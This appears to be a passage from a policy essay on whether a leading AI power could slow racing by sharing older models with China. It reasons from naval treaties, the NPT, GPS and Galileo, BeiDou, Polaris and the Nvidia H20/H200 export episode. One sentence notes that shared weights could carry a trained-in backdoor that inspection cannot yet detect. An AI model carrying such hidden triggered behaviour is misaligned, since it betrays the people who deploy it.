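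For lagged sharing, this means that a government's acceptance today would be little evidence that its successor would also accept. The naval arrangement lasted almost 15 years, which would be a great success for an AI agreement, and then collapsed although its terms had hardly changed. While it lasted, the Japanese navy still competed where the treaty allowed, by improving the quality of its ships and building types that the treaty did not cover. In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, Costlow (2022) argues that arms control usually moves competition into areas without limits in this way.

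### Germany takes 35 percent

In June 1935, while Japan was leaving an unequal naval agreement, Germany accepted one. The Anglo-German Naval Agreement limited the German fleet to 35 percent of British tonnage, with a higher limit for submarines. On paper, this was a much lower rank than the one Japan had just refused.

For Germany, however, the agreement was an improvement. The Treaty of Versailles had left it with a handful of old battleships and no submarines, and Britain was now approving ships that Germany had previously had no right to build. The ratio also barely constrained Hitler, because German shipyards needed years to reach it. He renounced the agreement in April 1939, after Britain had promised to defend Poland. Germany had still not built up to 35 percent in large surface ships, but by then it was planning a far bigger fleet.

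The agreement lasted less than four years, and for most of that time Germany could not have built more than it allowed. A follower that accepted an AI floor while already catching up as fast as it could would be in much the same position, so its signature would be little evidence of whether it was content to stay second.

### States that have lived with a lower rank

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the best evidence that official inequality can last. It took effect in 1970 and recognises only five states as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. More than 180 others have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Germany and Japan, both rich and technically advanced, have accepted the lower rank for about half a century.

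Several things make a lower rank easier to accept under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A non-nuclear state shares its rank with most of the world, so the treaty doesn't single it out. The nuclear powers promised to help the others with civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament, which makes the inequality temporary in principle. Many members never wanted a bomb or could not have built one, and Germany and Japan rely on American protection.

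India resembles China more closely than Japan does, as a large and ambitious state outside the American alliances. It refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, calling it discriminatory, and later built nuclear weapons. *Ascending order*, the source of Mukherjee's chapter on Japan, also covers India and argues that rising states tend to cooperate with institutions that have open membership and fair procedures, and to challenge those that do not. India also had security reasons to refuse, above all China's bomb, so its refusal doesn't isolate the effect of status any better than Japan's withdrawal does.

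China's nuclear history gives more reason to think it would accept the offer. For roughly half a century after its first test in 1964, China kept no more than a few hundred warheads, while the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands. Beijing evidently thought the ability to retaliate was enough and saw no need to match the leaders for the sake of rank. But it had built that arsenal itself, and no agreement fixed its size relative to anyone else's. China has since begun a large expansion. The National Interest cites a count of about 300 new missile silos under construction, says China is no longer content with a minimum deterrent, and compares it with the Japan of the 1930s. The silos alone cannot prove the motive implied by that comparison, since China may simply fear that better American weapons could destroy a small force.

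*Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) seeks to explain why China has pursued status less aggressively than Russia. It focuses on whether a state is rising or declining, which affects how much risk the state will take. A rising state can wait for recognition. Lagged sharing might make China less patient if it required China to agree to keep a rank it expects to outgrow.

### What Beijing says about dependence

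Chinese leaders talk about technology more as a matter of dependence than of rank. In April 2016, Xi Jinping called reliance on others for core internet technology China's greatest hidden danger. He compared a company that depends on foreign suppliers for its core components to a house built on someone else's foundations. In May 2018, he told China's leading scientists and engineers that the country could not get key core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he again called for self-reliance.

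Lagged sharing would mean receiving a core technology from abroad, and these speeches suggest that Beijing would treat shared models as a supplement to its own programme. They don't prove that it would refuse the offer. Xi was urging Chinese institutions to work harder, and a government can do that while still taking whatever foreign technology it can get.

Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar argument about who controls access in an April 2026 article, *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. Xiao describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as gatekeepers that help decide who gets advanced AI and on what terms. Xiao worries about a growing divide between those who control core technologies and those who depend on them, and thinks foreign restrictions are speeding up China's efforts to innovate at home. Xiao also says China benefits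 from an open international environment. A sharing offer would provide some of that openness, but the American government would still be the gatekeeper.

The official texts are less consistent on rank. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to reach a world-leading level by 2030 and to make China the world's *zhuyao* centre of AI innovation, which can mean either the "main" centre or a "major" one. When Xi met Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026, he asked for the two countries to be "partners, not rivals", which sounds like a request for equal standing. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who campaigns on AI policy, quotes the phrase in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. He also recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this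 had not ended well for the Soviet Union. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but it fits a fear that agreements with a stronger rival are a step towards losing.

Some experts doubt that Beijing is trying to finish first. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, research and government services, and are not aiming for AGI. He sees Chinese industry as competing instead to make models cheaper to run, get more people to use them, and put AI into robots and vehicles. Spending is consistent with his view. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned $650 billion for 2026 alone.

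If Chan is right, China should find second place fairly easy to accept, because using AI widely rarely requires the newest model. But guaranteeing second place would also prevent less racing, since a state that puts little value on being first already has little reason to race.

Chan's evidence is inconclusive, though. He attributes China's approach partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to shortages of chips and capital, and a state that lacks the means to compete for first place has good reason to say it isn't trying. DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI. Beijing's aims could also change if its leaders came to believe that having the best model would bring a decisive advantage. Chan also describes a drive for self-sufficiency in chips on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which is hard to reconcile with a government content to depend on others.

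Wide use of a country's models also brings status, and China can already claim to lead in this. According to Chan, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and developers from Japan to Africa build on them. This is what Larson and Shevchenko call creativity, which here means gaining recognition for something other than having the most capable model. An official supply of older American models would make China, which now provides free models to much of the world, a recipient of another country's models.

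## Do states stop building their own when they are offered access?

A state that felt no humiliation at being second might still keep its own AI programme in case the leader withdrew access. Like insurance, the programme would cost money every year but provide most of its benefit only if access ended.

Let *p* be the chance of losing access, *D* the damage to a state with nothing of its own, and *C* the cost of a domestic programme that would prevent the damage. The state should keep the programme if

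*p* × *D* > *C*.

In this example, the follower believes there is a 10 percent chance that the leader will break its word, which would mean a loss of 200. The expected loss is 20, so spending 15 on its own programme is justified. The follower does better to close the programme only if that chance falls below 7.5 percent (15/200).

A generous offer can give the follower more reason to hedge. As its hospitals, companies and ministries come to rely on the leader's models, a cut-off would do more damage. If *D* doubles to 400, the threshold falls to 3.75 percent, so the leader needs more trust to keep the follower's incentive to hedge from growing. Handing over weights limits the damage, because the follower would then lose only later models in a cut-off.

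Money already spent doesn't count in this calculation. If the follower has paid 9 of the 15, closing the programme saves only the remaining 6, and the threshold drops to 3 percent. An offer made late in a programme therefore has to be much more credible than one made before it starts.

The state also cannot wait until it loses access and then quickly build its own AI, because chip factories take years to build and people who know how to train large models find other work when their laboratory closes. Suppose that losing access does 40 in damage a year and that a state starting from nothing needs five years to replace what it lost, so the total damage is 200. A small core team costing 5 might shorten the wait to two years and cut the damage to 80. The table adds each option's cost to its expected damage.

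| Chance of losing access | No programme | Core team | Full programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6 | 7.4 | 15 |
| 10% | 20 | 13 | 15 |
| 20% | 40 | 21 | 15 |

At 10 percent the core team is the cheapest option, so an offer can shrink a programme without ending it. A leader who wants less racing would still benefit. A programme kept as insurance needs only to replace what the leader supplies, so it can run more slowly and carefully than one meant to come first.

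### Europe builds a second GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) resembles access to an AI model through a service. Anyone can use the signal, but the United States runs the satellites and can change it. The satellites broadcast a precise signal for American and allied forces and a standard one for everyone else, and for years the US military deliberately made the standard one less accurate. The military launched the first satellite in 1978 and declared the system operational for civilians in 1995.

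In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) announced on 1 May 2000 that the United States would stop degrading GPS signals at midnight. Civilian receivers would become up to ten times more accurate, and the signal would stay free. Clinton added that the United States had shown it could deny the signal in a region if its security was threatened.

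Europe was already planning its own system. The European Commission's *Galileo* (February 1999) proposed one that would cost 2.2 to 2.9 billion euros. The Commission objected to making the safety of European transport depend on a system outside European control. It also feared that the United States might charge for the signal once Europe could no longer develop an alternative quickly. And it wanted European companies to have a share of a market that it expected to reach 40 billion euros by 2005. The Commission thought a joint system would probably be the cheapest option, but it insisted on a share of control, which Washington refused, mainly for military reasons.

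Clinton's decision made the civilian GPS signal more accurate but left Washington in control of it. Three days later, the European Space Agency and the Commission opened a joint Galileo office in Brussels, according to ESA (2000). Three days was too little time for Europe to reverse course, but it did not do so later either. It kept building Galileo even after Washington decided in September 2007 to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal (*Selective Availability*, a US government page).

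The plans for Galileo probably improved the American offer. The UK Parliament's *Galileo*, a briefing from December 2000, attributes the end of the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals at least partly to those plans. A domestic programme can therefore be worthwhile even if foreign access never ends, because it can improve the terms of that access. The insurance formula leaves out this benefit. By the same logic, a leader in AI has more reason to offer a short lag to a follower that can manage without the offer.

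AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) reported that Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, warned European defence ministers in December 2001 that Galileo could cause security problems for NATO operations. The Commission replied in a note reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002). It argued that Europe would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years without Galileo. It also complained that one American company already refused to sell a key encryption component separately and offered only complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price. Agence Europe (2001) reported a speech in which Jacques Chirac, the French president, spoke of Europe becoming a "vassal", so rank mattered as well as security and trade.

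The insurance was expensive. By the end of 2000 the estimate had risen to 3.25 billion euros, of which planners hoped private investors would provide 1.5 billion. But charging for something that the United States gives away is hard, and taxpayers paid for the satellites. The French Court of Auditors later put Galileo's cost at about 11 billion dollars up to 2020, according to ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget*. Europe had spent half of this by the end of 2013, so cancelling the project then would have saved only the other half. Galileo's first test satellite was launched in December 2005, and its first services began in December 2016, eight years later than planned.

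Only part of this money went toward protecting Europe against losing GPS. Europeans kept using GPS throughout, and receivers that combine the two systems work better than receivers that use one, especially in cities. Some of the spending was also industrial policy. It is therefore impossible to tell how much Europe would have paid for protection alone. Even so, most of the countries involved were American allies in NATO, and the United States had never cut them off from GPS. If they would not rely on an American service alone, a rival is unlikely to.

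Galileo also grew beyond a modest fallback. In 2000, ESA described the design as state of the art and expected it to set the industry standard for the new century. Engineers and ministers rarely seek funding for a system slightly worse than one they can already use for free. For the same reason, an AI programme that a government kept as insurance could gradually turn into an effort to race.

Most countries, though, never built their own satellite navigation system. Canada, Australia and Brazil use GPS, while Japan and India built only regional systems. Free access does seem to be enough to keep states from building their own when they cannot easily afford to or do not much fear losing the service, but neither condition applies to China.

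### What really started BeiDou?

China completed its own global navigation system, BeiDou, with a launch on 23 June 2020 (Millner, Maksim and Huhmann, *BeiDou*, 2022). Press estimates put its cost at around 10 billion dollars. Two popular stories trace the project to the United States switching off China's access to GPS.

In the older story, from 1993, Washington wrongly suspected the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying material for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy got the surrounding countries to refuse the ship entry to their ports, and it spent 24 days in the Indian Ocean. According to Chinese accounts, the Americans also jammed its GPS receiver.

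The other story comes from a retired Chinese military official quoted anonymously in Minnie Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*. He said that during the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis, China fired three missiles into the sea near the Taiwanese port of Keelung. The first hit its target, but the Chinese lost track of the other two, which he blamed on the Americans denying them GPS.

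Neither incident can have given China the idea, because the engineer Chen Fangyun proposed navigation by two satellites in 1983. The government approved the first BeiDou project in 1994, two years before the missile test. The *Yinhe* affair could have helped to win that approval, and the missile test could have strengthened the case for the much larger second system, which is the subject of Chan's article. But the missile story rests on one man's memory, and a fault in the missiles or their receivers would also explain what he saw. The article also links the crisis to the Taiwanese president's call for "state-to-state" relations, which he made three years later, in 1999.

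Chinese officers' belief that the Americans could interfere with GPS matters more for hedging than whether they actually did. Chinese military officials said repeatedly that Washington might deny them GPS, and Clinton's statement publicly confirmed that it could. Losing GPS would also have done the most damage in a war with the United States, when a cut-off was most likely. In the formula, *p* and *D* therefore rise together for a rival but not for an ally. China kept using the civilian GPS signal in peacetime while it built the replacement.

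BeiDou is weaker evidence about what a better offer could have achieved, because the United States never promised China uninterrupted service and gave it no say in how GPS was run. ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* likewise objects that the military operators of GPS and its Russian counterpart did not guarantee uninterrupted service. Lagged sharing would at least include a promise of access.

### Britain says yes to Polaris and France says no

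In December 1962 the United States offered the same missile to two allies, and only one accepted. Britain, one of the two, had cancelled its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 and planned to buy Skybolt, which the Americans were developing for launch from bombers. But in 1962, before the offer, President John F. Kennedy decided to cancel Skybolt because of delays and rising costs.

Kennedy met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, at Nassau in the Bahamas. He offered to split the cost of finishing Skybolt, then suggested another air-launched missile. Macmillan declined both and asked about Polaris, which American submarines carried. The *Communiqué of John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan on nuclear defence systems* (1962) set out the terms. The United States would supply the missiles on a continuing basis, and Britain would build the submarines and the warheads. Britain would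 assign the force to NATO, but could use it alone if its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

Kennedy then made France a similar offer. He explained it to the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand, on 29 December 1962. Alphand reported in *Lettre de Hervé Alphand à Maurice Couve de Murville* (1962) that France too would be able to use the force either for the alliance or alone, where its higher interests required it. President Charles de Gaulle refused on 14 January 1963, at a press conference where he also rejected British entry into the European Economic Community (Steininger 1996, *Grossbritannien und de Gaulle*).

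The offer of Polaris was worth more to Britain than to France. Britain was the only country with which the United States shared nuclear secrets, and it could build a warhead that fitted the missile. Time's *France* reported in January 1963 that French warheads were too heavy for it. Without American help on warheads as well, France would have had the missiles for years before it could arm them.

The two governments also had different things to lose. Britain had given up its own missile and faced a gap in its defences once its bombers became obsolete. France had a programme under way. An earlier Time article, also headed *France*, put its cost at 1.3 billion dollars over five years, for 50 bombers, a few missiles and a nuclear-powered submarine. Critics in the French parliament argued, much as an American might argue to Beijing today, that the force would be expensive and would still leave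 France far behind the two superpowers, while West Germany could probably get American missiles and warheads for nothing by cooperating with NATO.

De Gaulle's answer concerned *p*. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as saying that France could not be certain that its American allies, themselves exposed to death, could protect it. A force that depended on Washington might fail France in the situation it was meant for.

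*A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* (Ball, 1963), an American official's memorandum to Kennedy, concluded that de Gaulle would accept help only if it came without political conditions. France later accepted quiet American technical advice on its warheads and missiles, as the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989, but kept its own force. A leading state that shares AI models should fear this outcome most.

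Britain's first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968, and France's first missile submarine in 1972. Britain has relied on American submarine missiles since 1968, and the supply has never stopped. This access replaced a large part of a national programme, but Britain kept its ability to design warheads and build submarines, and its right to fire on its own authority. What it kept corresponds roughly to the core team in the table.

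China today looks more like France because it has a working programme, doubts American promises, and would probably object to conditions. It is also a rival, whereas France was an ally that shared an enemy with the United States. Kennedy also offered France a missile that American submarines were then carrying, which was a better deal than getting older AI models after a delay.

### Offering protection instead

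An ally that promises to defend a state can also reduce that state's need for a weapon. Two statistical studies from 2014, Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* and Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, found that such commitments can make states less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

Promises of protection plausibly make states less likely to build their own bomb, although there are as few cases to study here as in the research on nuclear assistance. The effect is also far from complete, since Britain and France both kept their nuclear weapons as NATO members. Guarantors may also choose to protect states that were unlikely to build a bomb anyway, which would make the promises look more effective than they are.

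The larger difficulty for lagged sharing is that the promise would come from a rival. Security guarantees come from allies, who often station troops in the protected state, making it harder for them to stay out of a war. The United States would be promising to keep China from falling too far behind the United States itself. No third country could step in if Washington stopped deliveries, and China would want the guarantee because it feared American power.

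### American allies still pay for their own AI

In 2026 most American allies can buy access to the best released American models, and anyone can download open-weight models that are only months behind. Allied governments are still spending on domestic AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in November that Europe plans seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, costing about 30 billion euros. She said Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty would need at least 500 billion euros (Xinhua, 2026, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*).

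South Korea is paying for models as well as computing power. In August 2025 its government pledged 530 billion won, about 390 million dollars, to five domestic groups developing large models. The government wanted to depend less on foreign AI to protect national security and control over Korean data.

These sums look more like hedging than racing. The South Korean pledge is less than a thousandth of what the four largest American cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. It will not produce the world's best model, but it will keep people who know how to build one in the country. Europe's computing centres could run American or open-weight models as easily as European ones, and they will probably use American-designed chips. They would protect Europe if an American company cut off its service, but not if the US government also blocked chip sales. Both programmes are also meant to create jobs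 and industries, so, as with Galileo, only part of the money is insurance against losing access.

This kind of cut-off has already happened. The directive that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026 covered citizens of allied states as well as rival ones. Access returned within weeks, which offers some reassurance that a future cut-off would be short, but not that users would get much warning.

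*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, a forum post by a British author, argues that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should not try to build frontier AI, because they would struggle to catch up. Instead, it recommends ensuring that cutting off their access would hurt the Americans. These countries could host secure data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in those companies, and use their models so widely that the companies could not afford to lose the business. The post also recommends that they be ready to turn to China, and to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment, if Washington refused them access. In a reply, one reader worried that playing the two sides against each other would lead to chaos.

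These measures lower *p* in the insurance formula, so a country that succeeded with them would need less of a programme at home. China can use some of them, since it too can make a cut-off costly through trade. But it has no other supplier of frontier models if the United States cuts it off, so its only fallback is its own programme, much of which it has already paid for. China would therefore need to trust Washington much more than South Korea does before it gave up that programme, and its response to older American chips gives some idea of how far it is from doing so.

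## What did China do when it was offered older American AI chips?

The closest real test of lagged sharing involves the chips used to train and run AI models. Since 2025 the United States has offered China two such chips, Nvidia's H20 and then its H200, both weaker than the company's best. Chinese companies wanted them, but the Chinese government let in only a small share, and Chinese chipmakers kept growing.

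### From a set distance to the widest possible lead

Before 2022, American controls on chip exports were meant to keep China a couple of generations behind, so the level they allowed rose as technology advanced. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that this was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. The October 2022 controls put his view into practice by holding China to a fixed level of performance while American chips kept improving, an approach that Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls "freeze-in-place". Washington also gave less weight to the old objection that banning a product achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere.

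Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023 to comply with a tightened version of these rules. The company cut the chip's raw computing power so much that it was a poor choice for training large models. But its memory suited it to inference, or running a finished model for users.

On 9 April 2025, during a tariff fight with Beijing, the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", meaning Nvidia's chips and the software that runs on them. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would earn less money and get less practice if customers stayed with Nvidia. In August the government agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15 percent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026).

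Lutnick also suggested that the United States had allowed H20 sales in exchange for Chinese rare earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade. If Lutnick was right, China got access to the chip by pressuring Washington, which gave it little reason to depend more on American goodwill.

By October 2025, China had banned its companies from buying the H20 chip, according to *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* (Smith and Burack, 2025), a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 had already technically excluded the chip.

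### H200s pile up in Hong Kong

The next chip offered, Nvidia's H200, was much better. It is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it can train advanced models and Chinese chips have yet to match it, so the offer had immediate value to China.

In December 2025, after an autumn summit with Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for these exports case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The chips, made by a Taiwanese company, had to go through the United States for testing and were subject to a 25 percent tariff there before going on to China. By May Washington had approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*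 (2026) reports that each could buy up to 75,000 chips, or 750,000 in total.

Few of the chips arrived. China's state planning agency insisted on approving every purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, an American trade official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had shipped (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips that summer, and several other large companies later got similar amounts. Regulators wanted buyers to keep most of the chips they were allowed in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

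AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November. Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited quantities for training, but wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference. China might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, little more than a quarter of what Washington was willing to sell.

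On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the number Washington had approved. Kress did not say whether shipments would resume or why they had stopped, so Beijing's import limits are a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

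The US government tightened its own rules in the same week. The new licence requirement for remote access to American chips applies above a threshold equal to roughly 750 H200s, by Morrison Foerster's figures. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Senate proposals that would go further, including letting Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China.

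One part of the rule, however, removes a legal obstacle for a government that wants to share older models with China. It deletes an export-control category for AI model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. Making sharing easier was probably not the purpose, since the category disappeared along with most of a wider set of Biden-era rules.

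### China's chipmakers through two relaxations

If access to American chips reduces the incentive to build domestic ones, Chinese chipmakers should have lost ground when Washington relaxed its controls. Smith and Burack estimate that China has spent more than $150 billion on a domestic chip industry since 2014. China therefore began hedging eight years before the freeze, when it could still buy chips close to the best available. The total doesn't show how much spending accelerated after the October 2022 controls, but Rhodium Group thinks they greatly strengthened the drive for self-reliance.

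Huawei's output is harder to establish. An American official estimated that it could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while other estimates were closer to a million. The research company IDC counts more than 300,000 chips shipped by Huawei in the first half of 2025. The official's estimate and IDC's count could both be right, because shipments can include parts that Huawei did not make in China. According to Rhodium Group, Huawei had used two little-known Chinese companies as fronts to obtain the central component of its AI chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

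TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's figures for the first half of 2026. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent from a year earlier to 678,000, which implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. The table combines these numbers with Fudan University's figure for Chinese chipmakers' share in 2025.

| Period | American policy | Nvidia's shipments in China | Huawei's shipments | Share of all Chinese chipmakers |
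|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | H20 allowed until April | about 1.2 million | over 300,000 | no figure |
| All of 2025 | H20 allowed again from July, H200 promised in December | no figure | no figure | over 41% |
| January to June 2026 | H200 licences case by case | 678,000 | 572,000 | at least 47% |

The 47 percent figure covers only the five largest Chinese suppliers. In *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Li (2026) put the share of all Chinese suppliers above half in July. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than the year before.

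Chinese chipmakers did not shrink after either relaxation. But few H200s had arrived by the end of June, so the figures cover industry growth while the chips were on offer but hardly any were in use. IDC attributes Nvidia's decline to American restrictions on its supply. Nobody knows whether Huawei would have sold as many chips if 750,000 H200s had been running in Chinese data centres.

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is also unclear. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive until November, told investors that it had fallen from 95 percent to zero, but IDC put it at 34 percent. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say which products it counted, or whether they included Nvidia's most advanced chips. The difference may come partly from weaker cards that Nvidia could sell without special permission and partly from chips that reached China through intermediaries.

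### A scale that rewards the follower's progress

The argument for selling the H20 was that Huawei would take the Chinese market if Nvidia could not compete there. Rhodium Group saw this as a return to the sliding scale, except that the permitted level would rise as Chinese chips improved instead of staying a fixed distance behind the leader, because each Chinese improvement would make the existing limit pointless.

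Rhodium Group argues that such a scale gives China an extra reason to invest in its own chips. A better Huawei chip is useful in itself, and it also forces Washington to allow better Nvidia chips. If Chinese progress paused, Washington would lose its reason to relax the controls again.

Suppose the best American chip has a performance of 100 today, the best Chinese chip has 40, and American performance doubles every two years. In two years, the best Chinese chip will either still be at 40 or have doubled to 80. The table compares three rules: no sales, sales of chips up to 20 percent better than China's own, and sales of American chips that are at least two years old.

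| American rule | Best chip available to China if its programme stands still | Best chip available if its programme reaches 80 | Gain from the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Up to 20% better than China's own | 48 | 96 | 48 |
| At least two years old | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If American chip sales are pegged to China's progress, China's own chip programme adds more than it would with no sales. But if they are pegged to the age of the American product, China will be able to buy today's best American chip in two years whatever its own engineers achieve, so their work adds nothing until they can build a better one. This favours basing the lag on the age of the leader's models rather than on what the follower can build.

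Even in the last row, China has good reasons to keep its programme. The calculation covers only the best chip available, so it leaves out quantity, the risk that Washington will stop sales, and the kind of bargaining power that Galileo seems to have given Europe.

The H200 offer does not exactly match either type of rule. The chip was from an earlier American generation, as it would be under a lag, but Washington never promised to release the next generation on any date. China could not count on getting Blackwell chips later by holding back now, and recent events suggested that Washington responded to pressure and China's domestic progress. The episode therefore tests China's response to a single, discretionary offer rather than to a standing promise.

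American controls on chipmaking equipment also complicate the argument. Rhodium Group expected Washington to keep these controls while relaxing those on finished chips, because the equipment controls slow Huawei's production. If they slow it enough, China can't push a sliding scale up very quickly, however much it would gain from doing so.

### Beijing refused, but its companies did not

Chinese companies' behaviour gives some support to Lutnick's view. AsiaOne cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that by the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over 35 billion dollars at list price. These companies would presumably have bought most of the H200s if Beijing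 had let them.

Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips partly because they have written much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Moving that code to Huawei's newer equivalent takes time and causes errors. Smith and Burack mention that DeepSeek delayed a model after technical problems with training on Chinese chips. Huawei was reportedly working on software to run CUDA programs on its own chips, which would make switching easier.

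The import limits suggest that Beijing also thought American chips could slow the development of domestic ones. If companies were going to buy just as many Huawei chips anyway, the government would have little reason to keep H200s out. Access to American chips may well make Chinese companies slower to become self-reliant, but offering that access may still fail as a policy because the government can see the same effect and block the purchases. Trump gave a similar explanation in May 2026, when he said that China had chosen not to approve the purchases because "they want to develop their own".

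The opposing view is that American chips let Chinese developers train better models now while China's chipmakers catch up. Smith and Burack expect Chinese companies to buy as many American chips as they can until Huawei's chips are good enough, and then to drop Nvidia. Rhodium Group likewise doubted that the H20 would discourage investment in Huawei, because Chinese companies had learned over the previous three years to prepare for another cut-off.

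Beijing's distinction between training and inference fits this second view better. Beijing allowed some American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserved inference for domestic suppliers, which gave them customers. Imports filled gaps in the national programme without replacing it. A government could treat shared AI models the same way, letting its laboratories use them for research while requiring hospitals and ministries to buy domestic models. The leader would then help the follower's researchers without taking any customers from the follower's developers, which is the worst combination for a policy meant to slow racing.

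Some of Beijing's reluctance to accept older chips may have been a way of bargaining for newer ones. Smith and Burack noted in 2025 that China was rejecting the H20 but remaining open to the B30A, a more powerful chip that Nvidia was designing for export and that Chinese companies could not yet replicate. In talks about AI models, China might similarly reject a twelve-month lag in the hope of getting a six-month one.

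### Would a better offer have worked?

China had several reasons to refuse that had little to do with the age of the chips. By the time the H200 became available, the US had spent more than three years trying to hold China back. It had banned the H20 and allowed it again within a few months, then raised its share of the revenue from 15 percent for the H20 to 25 percent for the H200. The US commerce secretary had also said publicly that he wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

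According to Fudan University's analysis, the compulsory stop in the United States also raised fears of tampering and hidden access, and accepting the tariff and the tests would amount to recognising American authority over China's supply of computing power. This is the university's interpretation, not an official Chinese explanation, but it fits Xi's long-standing warnings about relying on others for core technologies.

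China might have accepted an untaxed, legally binding promise with no inspection, but Fudan University's analysis gives only limited support for this. It objects to "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access, which suggests that better terms would help. But it also says China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers unstable or insecure. Bauerle Danzman, who criticizes American policy from the American side, thinks Washington's deal-making has confirmed Beijing's existing assumption that the United States would use its technological position coercively. A single generous offer would not quickly change that assumption.

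Chips also differ from AI models in ways that make the comparison uncertain. Every H200 that ByteDance buys can mean one fewer sale for Huawei, which needs sales to pay for factories and improve its manufacturing. Beijing could accept model weights, give copies to a few laboratories and keep them off the market, so that Chinese developers lost no sales. A country also needs a continuing supply of chips as its use of AI grows, whereas weights keep working after deliveries stop. For both reasons, China should find shared weights easier to accept than chips.

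Other differences suggest that China would refuse older American models. Its best models are only three to eight months behind, so the offer would give it much less than the H200 did. Chinese engineers would also worry that the weights had been tampered with, since developers can train a model to behave differently in rare situations and nobody can yet rule this out by inspection. Beijing would like access through a service even less, because the leading state could see every request.

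Washington also offered to sell the chips without asking China to slow its AI programme. A leader that made restraint a condition of sharing would be asking for more, and China turned down most of the chips it could have bought even without that condition.

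## What would stealing the newest model still be worth?

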